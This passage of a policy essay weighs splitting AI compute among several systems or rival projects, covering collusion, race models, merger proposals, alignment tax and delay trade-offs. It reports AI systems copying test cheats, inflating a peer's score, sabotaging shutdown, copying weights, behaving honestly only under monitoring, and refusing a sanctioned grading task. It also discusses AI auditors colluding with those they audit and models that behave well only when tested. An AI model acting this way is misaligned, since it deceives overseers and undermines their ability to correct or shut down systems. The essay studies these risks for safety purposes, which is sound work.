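The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results can't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

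### Whether models protect one another

Potter and colleagues tested something closer to collusion in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave a model a routine job, such as grading another AI agent's work, where following the instructions would get that agent shut down. The model learned about its past dealings with the other agent from company files or a stored summary.

All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other agent, by inflating its score, interfering with the shutdown, copying its weights elsewhere or behaving honestly only when they expected monitoring. The rates varied widely and reached as high as 99 percent. Models protected the other agent more strongly when the two had worked together well, but sometimes did so even when they recognised it as uncooperative. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect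 other AI models* (2026) that the prompts didn't mention protecting a peer.

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the eight models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. The size of the effect was less stable, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI.

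That makes loyalty among AI systems a poor explanation. The models may just be lenient when their judgment would end someone's job or existence. This is still a problem for an owner who needs strict reviewers, but it is easier to design around than a conspiracy. The owner could keep a reviewer from learning whose work it is grading or what its grade will lead to. Some models, especially two Claude models, openly refused to continue because they considered the shutdown unethical. An owner can at least see a refusal and send the work to another reviewer.

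The replication also found that in one model family, Qwen3.5, protection became less common as models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, though not steadily. If the same is true of other families, splitting training compute could produce reviewers that are weaker and more lenient.

### Institutions for many agents

Preventing collusion can create other problems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of AI systems can fail: systems with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, systems with opposed goals may come into conflict, and systems may collude, cooperating when people need them to compete. An owner who gives the systems opposed goals to prevent collusion makes conflict more likely, and one who cuts communication between them makes coordination harder. Hammond and colleagues also warn of emergent agency, in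 which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar possibility, called patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence first appears in a group of agents with complementary skills, though no single agent is generally intelligent. If that happened, limiting each system's compute wouldn't limit what the group could do, and testing each system separately could miss the danger.

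One proposal is to put the agents in a virtual economy that is partly or wholly sealed off from the real one. Agents would trade with each other under market rules, while people audited the transactions and tracked each agent's reputation. Reputation could deter cheating because an agent caught cheating would lose future work.

However, markets and reputations depend on repeated dealings and visible actions, and Drexler listed both among the conditions that make collusion easier. The experiments support this, since cheating spread through a shared record and models were more lenient towards agents with a good history. An owner could reduce the risk by showing reputation records to auditors but hiding them from the agents that review one another. This could only be a partial solution, because agents that trade repeatedly would still learn something about each other.

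People would also struggle to monitor the systems quickly enough. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and that interactions among agents may come to outnumber those involving people. AI auditors would then have to do most of the checking, and the owner would again need to know whether the auditors might collude with the agents they audit.

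*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for economies of agents, notes that rigorous safety certification could raise an agent's compute costs and slow it down, leaving it at a disadvantage against less regulated agents. Rival owners would therefore each have a reason to skip such checks, whereas a single owner can impose the same checks on every system.

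## Dividing compute among rival projects

Unlike a single owner, rivals have a reason to skip safety checks, so dividing compute among them affects how carefully people build AI as well as how capable it is. Some proposals would end the rivalry by merging the leading American and allied companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) examines how this would affect the speed of progress, racing, the concentration of power and the protection of model weights from theft. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging is probably bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they call the question very unclear.

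### How much compute a merger would combine

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It expressed each estimate as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

| Developer | Thousands of H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
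| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

Together they had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the lag formula puts a merged project 11 months ahead of OpenAI, or 6 months ahead if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year. On METR's trend, a model six months ahead can do tasks about three times as long. The 6-month lead would shrink to 4 months if every estimate in the table were at the end of its range that makes the lead smallest, and grow to 9 if every estimate were at the opposite end.

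The merged project could gain more by using less compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to run its products. If the other companies also used about half, and the merged project moved all of that compute to research, it would have seven times OpenAI's research compute and a lead of about 9 months. But it would give up its revenue and leave the public with much less access to AI. A less drastic option would be to stop duplicating experiments, which the companies now do because they keep their results secret.

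But the chips would be hard to use as one machine. They come from several manufacturers and are spread across many sites, so the largest single training run might grow by less than 3.5 times. The developers also rent much of their hardware. Five cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a merger of developers would not by itself put the chips under one owner.

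The largest shares have probably become more equal since then. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the rest of the industry, they could come to hold much of the world's compute without any merger. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would end with only one company, because two projects can split the revenue from AGI and both cover their costs if that revenue is more than twice the cost of training it.

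### Whether a merged project would be slower

A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it would lose the competition that pushes companies to try new methods. Hadshar and Davidson list both as reasons it might not be faster, but they have no measurements of either.

If a merged project starts 6 months ahead because of its extra compute but then progresses 25 percent more slowly than the separate companies would have, its lead disappears after two years. If it is only 10 percent slower, the lead lasts five years. This calculation may understate the benefit of merging, because it treats the extra compute as a one-off gain, although researchers with more compute can also run more experiments. If AGI arrives within two or three years, moderate bureaucracy would therefore not cancel the gain from combining compute, but over a decade it easily could.

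### A model of the race

A merger might also let developers take more care, because no rival would be about to overtake them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability decides the race when μ is large, but a small μ narrows the gaps in capability, so a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

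A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

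s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong, while taking fewer precautions still helps it just as much.

The result depends on what the teams know about capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it gives up enough safety to discourage the runner-up. With e at 1, the strongest team's level of safety equals the difference between the two teams' capabilities, so a close race is very dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

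| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

Merging four teams into two lowers the risk of disaster wherever there is any, and so does reducing the enmity between them. However, having fewer teams can raise the risk when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With the importance of ability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

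The model is less informative about a merger into a single project. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety, and total safety always works, so the risk is zero by assumption. A real project with no competitors could still build something dangerous by mistake, or hurry because its leaders wanted results.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In this model the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) added luck for two teams and found that public knowledge of capabilities was then often safer than private knowledge. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close, and the first effect is larger when a small lead doesn't guarantee a win. Luck in AI development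 seems realistic, so openness between rivals is probably less dangerous than it appears in the table.

The effect of the number of rivals on safety is also disputed. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. Under that assumption, a single developer is the safest case, and two rivals are the most dangerous as long as neither values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. With more rivals, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins.

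Polborn reached a different result in a later model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Of these models, this one is the closest to splitting a fixed amount of compute. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

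In all these models, one developer is better than several, at least as far as racing is concerned. The models differ on whether five developers are worse than two, so they give much less support for merging only some of the developers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares merging with a rule that binds every company. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Catastrophe becomes less likely if companies go through this period slowly, because safety research has more time to accumulate.

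| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| The common rule that is best for the companies | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the risk levels are not evidence about the real risk, and comparing the rows is more useful. Under Gan's assumptions, a modest rule for three companies lowers the risk slightly more than going from three companies to two. Such a rule might therefore provide most of the benefit of a merger, if somebody could enforce it. The best rule seems unattainable because it would limit capabilities research to 0.06 percent of each company's compute.

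Later events give little support to Hadshar and Davidson's view that it is pretty feasible to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies. In September 2026 all five companies and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

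Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and may win customers with safer products. The race models don't include these benefits, and nobody knows whether they offset the pressure to cut corners.

### Racing with China and protecting the weights

A single Western project would still have rivals elsewhere. Hadshar and Davidson observe that a faster American project could reduce racing with China, because a country with a long lead can afford to slow down at the most dangerous stage. On the middle estimate, combining the five companies' compute would give the project about 6 more months that it could spend on safety.

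China might not let the lead grow, though. It could merge its own projects, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A project that a government created to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop. And a follower that is further behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Governments may not behave like players in a game, but the result fits the behaviour of weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

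The effect on theft of model weights is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, perhaps fewer models, more money and closer help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew large enough, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson expect that the weights would be harder to steal but that China would want them more. A merger might therefore keep the weights from criminals and smaller states while doing little to keep them from China.

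### Power and access

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a merger is more about people's goals than the AI's. With several projects, the staff of one have the knowledge to recognise misconduct in another and a reason to expose it. For example, they could notice that a rival's model was secretly loyal to the rival's leaders. A merger would remove these outside experts. It would also bring the project closer to the government, since a president can work more closely with one project than with five.

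Customers would also lose if a single project replaced competing companies. Competing companies have to sell their best models soon and cheaply, or a rival will. A single project could keep its strongest systems for itself, leaving everyone else relatively weaker. At worst, a small group could use these systems to seize power permanently.

A well-designed centralized project could reduce the danger. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to merge projects but proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new training runs, protected channels for staff who disagree, and risk levels at which work must stop. Hadshar and Davidson answer that such limits are policies,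 which people can reverse. A company with competitors, however, must sell its products to survive, whatever its leaders prefer.

This seems to be their strongest argument, although it also applies to several projects if one of them gets far enough ahead. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they weigh the danger of misaligned AI against the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and acknowledge that a higher risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They say they could also be wrong because regulators may fail to stop racing, governments may be unable to secure several projects at once, and China may lack the chips to respond to a merger. They don't discuss another point in favour of merging, which is that more projects could mean more chances of building a dangerous system. They are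 more confident that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

### Arrangements between one project and several

Hadshar and Davidson suggest an intermediate design that merges only the most expensive part of the work. A central project does the pre-training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which adapt and sell them. As with any jointly trained base model, this design keeps most of the capability of combined compute, but every company's model inherits the base model's faults. The design would restore some competition for customers, though the central project could cut off any company's access to the models.

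The companies could instead stay separate but have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Another rule would require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so if it grows twelvefold a year, rivals could never be more than about 11 months behind. The rule limits the leader's power, but more companies would hold the weights of strong models, giving thieves more chances to steal them.

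Sharing discoveries can also give companies less reason to race. In Gan's model, companies that publish every discovery immediately slow down as much as they would under the best common rule, because nobody can get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication comes with delays and also helps foreign rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public project that puts safety first could also, in some circumstances, make private firms more careful without replacing them.

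The most detailed proposal comes from the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Other countries that agreed to stop such training runs would get cheap access and a share of the equity.

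The project would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as would otherwise happen. On the middle estimate, that would give it a lead of 5 to 11 months, which MacAskill wants it to use to slow down at crucial moments. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in return for more control over its development.

MacAskill's proposal would divide control of the project while keeping its compute together. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. Compared with a purely American project, this would make it harder for one government to use AGI to dominate the others, the danger that worried Hadshar and Davidson most. MacAskill tentatively considers it the best feasible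 option, but he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the power that even a group of democracies would hold. A project with nine founders could also easily be slower than any company.

The founders would also need protection against a member that broke the agreement. MacAskill would place half the data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries. This alone gives only weak protection, because a country that seized half the compute would be set back by just over three months on the middle estimate. He therefore adds switches that let the founders' leaders shut down the data centres, and encryption that divides the weights among the founders so that two thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. Both safeguards would have to keep working even if the country trying to disable them had soldiers at the site.

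## When a loss of capability is worth the added safety

MacAskill's project would give up some speed at crucial moments in return for safety. Similarly, an owner who splits compute among several AI systems gives up some capability to make them safer. To judge whether this is worthwhile, the owner needs to measure the loss and the gain in the same unit. A simple choice is expected benefit, the value of success multiplied by its probability.

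### The break-even loss

Let the benefits of a concentrated system be 1 if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe. If it causes a catastrophe with probability p₁, its expected benefit is 1 − p₁. A split causes a catastrophe with probability p₂ and loses a fraction c of the benefits, so its expected benefit is (1 − c)(1 − p₂). The split is worth making when

c < (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − p₂)

The numerator is the reduction in risk. The denominator is the chance that no catastrophe happens when compute is split, because the owner loses the fraction c only in that case. If splitting lowers the risk from 10 to 8 percent, the limit is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2 percent. If the systems share so many faults that p₂ is no lower than p₁, splitting is not worth any loss of capability.

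A four-way split shortens a model's time horizon by a factor of 3.6 in the middle estimate, but it doesn't reduce the benefits by the same factor. If the weaker models eventually do the same work nearly seven months later, the only loss comes from the delay. Someone who values benefits 3 percent less for each year of delay would count this as a 1.7 percent loss and accept the split. At 5 percent a year, the loss is 2.8 percent, which is too much for the added safety to justify.

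The formula leaves out the value of what people already have. If a catastrophe would also destroy the existing world, and that world is worth v times as much as the benefits of AI, the limit is (1 + v) times as large. It doubles to 4.3 percent when v is 1 and reaches 22 percent when v is 9.

It also treats the two risks as known and fixed. Nobody can measure the difference between a 10 and an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and the owner's behaviour can change the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more. An owner who feels safer after a split might therefore release the systems sooner or test them less, and so lose the added safety.

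### A careless rival

Suppose a careless rival is building a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, p₃. If the lag from the split hands the rival the lead with probability r, the total risk is (1 − r)p₂ + r × p₃. The split lowers the total risk only when

r < (p₁ − p₂) / (p₃ − p₂)

With risks of 10, 8 and 20 percent, that is 2/12, or about 17 percent. The table shows how both limits change with the inputs.

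| Risk, concentrated | Risk, split | Risk, rival | Largest worthwhile loss of benefits, without a rival | Largest acceptable chance that the rival takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 20% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 30% | 24% | 60% | 7.9% | 17% |

The last column stays the same when all three risks rise or fall in proportion, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on it, but they will disagree about how much capability to give up.

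The two limits also interact. If splitting gives the rival a 10 percent chance of taking the lead, the total risk is 9.2 percent, and the largest worthwhile loss falls from 2.2 percent to about 1 percent, assuming the rival's success would be worth as much to the world as the owner's. The calculation also assumes that a concentrated system would certainly have kept the lead. If the rival would have won 20 percent of the time anyway, splitting lowers the risk as long as the rival's chance after the split stays below 33 percent.

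The value of r depends mostly on how far ahead the owner is. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety. In the middle estimate, halving its training compute would delay each of its models by more than three months, so a rival would very probably overtake it. If that rival were twice as dangerous as a concentrated Anthropic system, the split would raise the total risk. If every developer had to make the same split, none would lose its place and r would be close to zero.

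People have recently argued over almost the same question. The writer Scott Alexander opposes what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that careful AI companies should stop whatever their rivals do. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues partly that a worldwide pause probably won't happen, and that stopping unilaterally lowers the chances of survival if the race continues. In the terms used here, he thinks p₃ is well above p₁ and r is high.

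Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to saying powerful AI is dangerous but "we are the good guys", which is also what openly nationalistic supporters of a race say. His objection matters for the formula because each developer estimates for itself how dangerous its rivals are. If a rival's system is actually no riskier than the owner's concentrated one, the limit on r is 100 percent, and fear of losing the lead is no reason to avoid a split.

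A conditional commitment would avoid some of this problem. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends pauses in which a company resumes training if others don't pause in response. On similar terms, an owner could split the compute used to run models, since it can return the whole site to one model at any time. Training compute is harder to split conditionally, because four finished models can't be turned into the one large model that the same budget would have produced. Alexander prefers a mutual pause, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026), so the dispute is mostly about what to do when agreement fails.

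### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for what developers give up by building an aligned AI system, one that does what people intend, instead of an unaligned one. In their entry for the AI Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara explain that the tax can be extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance. Developers would have no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero, and an aligned system would be useless if the tax took away all its performance.

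*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures a safer model's lost performance by how much extra compute it needs at run time to catch up. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to catch up has a tax of 100 percent. In a competitive market, even a 10 percent tax might be too high, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used, although the other two also differed from it in other ways.

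By this standard, splitting training compute is very inefficient. Based on the web-text figures for one-billion-weight models, an ensemble of two would need roughly 28 percent more training compute to match the concentrated model, and an ensemble of four about twice as much.

A developer may therefore refuse a split that would be good for the world. Seven months is a small part of the time over which people will benefit from AI, but it can be longer than a model stays competitive. The developer would lose most of its sales, while nearly all the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe would go to other people.

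According to the LessWrong page *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between developers being willing to accept the tax and someone finding ways to reduce it. Sometimes reducing it is easy. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), further training of a small Llama model on human preferences raised its alignment score from 61.6 to 65.4 but lowered its average on general tests from 76.9 to 71.5. Training on a randomly chosen part of the data produced 84 percent of the gain but only 39 percent of the loss.

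A safety measure can even make a system more useful. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of a base GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Splitting compute has no similar record of appealing to customers, although it could sacrifice little capability on work that divides well.

The necessary safety tax may also change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* suggests that it will probably be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, an owner could keep one system for now and wait until that stage to make a split that would greatly reduce capability.

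### Delays that people already propose

A developer can wait instead of weakening its systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow capability growth so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit meant to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Under this limit, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would wait before using it to improve later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposed wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase.

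That is two to three months, slightly less than the lag from halving training compute. But the wait applies again to each new generation of models, so its effects can add up, whereas the lag from a split stays the same if compute and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. In the model, this wait delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty. The middle estimate of the lag from a four-way split is longer than these delays.

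Delaying one step of the work may have far less effect. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had held back some training. In Lifland's model, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

So far Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14 days, as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that over six generations of models this would add up to 84 days, which he considers absurdly short for a technology that might kill everyone. He also criticises Amodei for being willing to wait 60 days only if competitors do too. A company with that policy is unlikely to accept a lag of three months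 or more on its own.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by saying the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that slowing down is right but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead. If he is correct, a few months gained by any method would reduce the risk only slightly, so only a small loss of capability would be worth accepting in exchange.

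A developer that delays deploying its strongest model can study it in the meantime, which it could not do if it had split the training compute and never built that model. Months of delay are therefore probably more useful to safety research than months of lag in capability, provided the developer can keep the finished model under control.

### How values change the limit

How much is lost through delay depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ biological humans, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. For someone who wants to maximise the total number of worthwhile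 lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

On this view, almost any real reduction in risk justifies a split, because losing seven months out of a billion years means losing less than a billionth of the benefits. However, the 17 percent limit on a rival's chance of taking the lead stays the same, because it compares one risk with another. Caring more about the future makes a longer lag acceptable only if someone more dangerous doesn't take the lead as a result.

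Bostrom noted in the same paper that the answer changes for people who care mainly about those who exist now or will come to exist anyway. They have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for people alive today. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately, instead of never, then raises life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies

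(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, but a split only delays it. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day. If superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths, a delay of 6.7 months would mean about 35 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 percent would save about 160 million lives on average, out of roughly 8 billion. On this count the split is clearly worthwhile, and it would be with any delay up to about two and a half years.

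Bostrom's own simplified model justifies a shorter delay. It assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about three times the real rate, so the average person has 40 years left. The longest worthwhile delay is then about 10 months. A four-way split would be worthwhile if it caused a delay of 6.7 months, but not if the delay were 12 months, the estimate that ignores improvements in algorithms. Both calculations assume that the benefits depend on the most advanced systems. If weaker models could develop the same medicines, fewer people would die because of the delay.

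When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. Often the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. This counts against splitting training compute, which puts the delay before the system exists. He also notes that old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens the best delay.

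In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom defends the paper in its LessWrong discussion by saying that he examined one ethical view separately and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. Someone who gives even moderate weight to future generations would accept longer delays than the paper's tables show.

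### Other safety uses of the same compute

Even a split that meets all these conditions may be a poor choice if the same compute could improve safety more in another way. Suppose an owner trains one system on 75 percent of the compute and uses the other 25 percent to test it. On the middle estimate, this sets the system back by 1.4 months, compared with 6.7 for a four-way split. The split would be the better choice only if it reduced the risk by considerably more than the extra testing did.

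Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the limits of testing with a simple model in which a system whose true risk is x fails each test with probability x. The chance of passing three tests in a row is less than 1 percent for a system with an 80 percent risk, 51 percent for one with a 20 percent risk, and 73 percent for one with a 10 percent risk. Such tests would quickly expose a terrible system but would rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the system fails. The calculation also doesn't account for systems that behave well only when tested.

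Another option is to monitor a system as it works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor that could read a model's written reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than one that saw only its actions and answers. Monitors also improved when they had more compute to run on. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, with a small loss of capability that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

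Some safety methods need very little extra compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved models' later behaviour by adding synthetic text to their training data, with only a marginal effect on general capability. According to the paper, developers will probably adopt safety methods more readily if they are simple and barely reduce performance. Splitting training compute is more complicated and reduces performance more.

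An unequal split might be a good compromise. With 90 percent of the training budget, the main model would be only about half a month behind one trained on the whole budget. The other 10 percent could train an independent reviewer, which would be about 11 months behind. The reviewer could catch some errors and raise an alarm, but it couldn't restrain the main model by force. An owner who mainly wants a second opinion has little reason to divide training compute equally, while one who wants the systems to restrain each other has to accept the much larger loss of capability that an equal split brings.

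### Whether weaker systems are safer

Some of the safety gained by splitting compute comes from making each system weaker. Weaker models are less able to escape control, hide their aims or help someone build a weapon. If that is the main benefit, the owner could get it by training one smaller model and leaving the rest of the hardware idle or using it for testing. Suppose one large model has a 10 percent risk, one quarter-sized model 9 percent, and four quarter-sized models that check each other 8 percent. Then only one point of the two-point reduction in risk comes from having several systems.

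The reply is that weak systems are also worse at preventing harm. Amodei expects capable AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. Bostrom similarly says that one way a pause could backfire is by prolonging exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. If such dangers have a 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, a 6.7-month lag adds about two percentage points of risk, which cancels the whole gain in the first example.

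How much a split would set back safety research depends on whether the weaker models can do the work at all. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that automated alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, so it could bear a tax of 10 or even 100 times the compute. If the research would normally take 1 percent of the cost of developing a new system, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that only to 11 percent. But running weaker models with more compute can't always make up for their missing ability, as the groups of small Llama models showed. A split could slow the research a little or stop it, depending on how hard the remaining problems are.

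Defence and attack also use many of the same skills, so if a split weakens the owner's systems, people are safer from those systems but more exposed to everyone else's. Splitting is most worthwhile when rivals are weak or bound by the same rule, and least worthwhile when a careless competitor is close behind.
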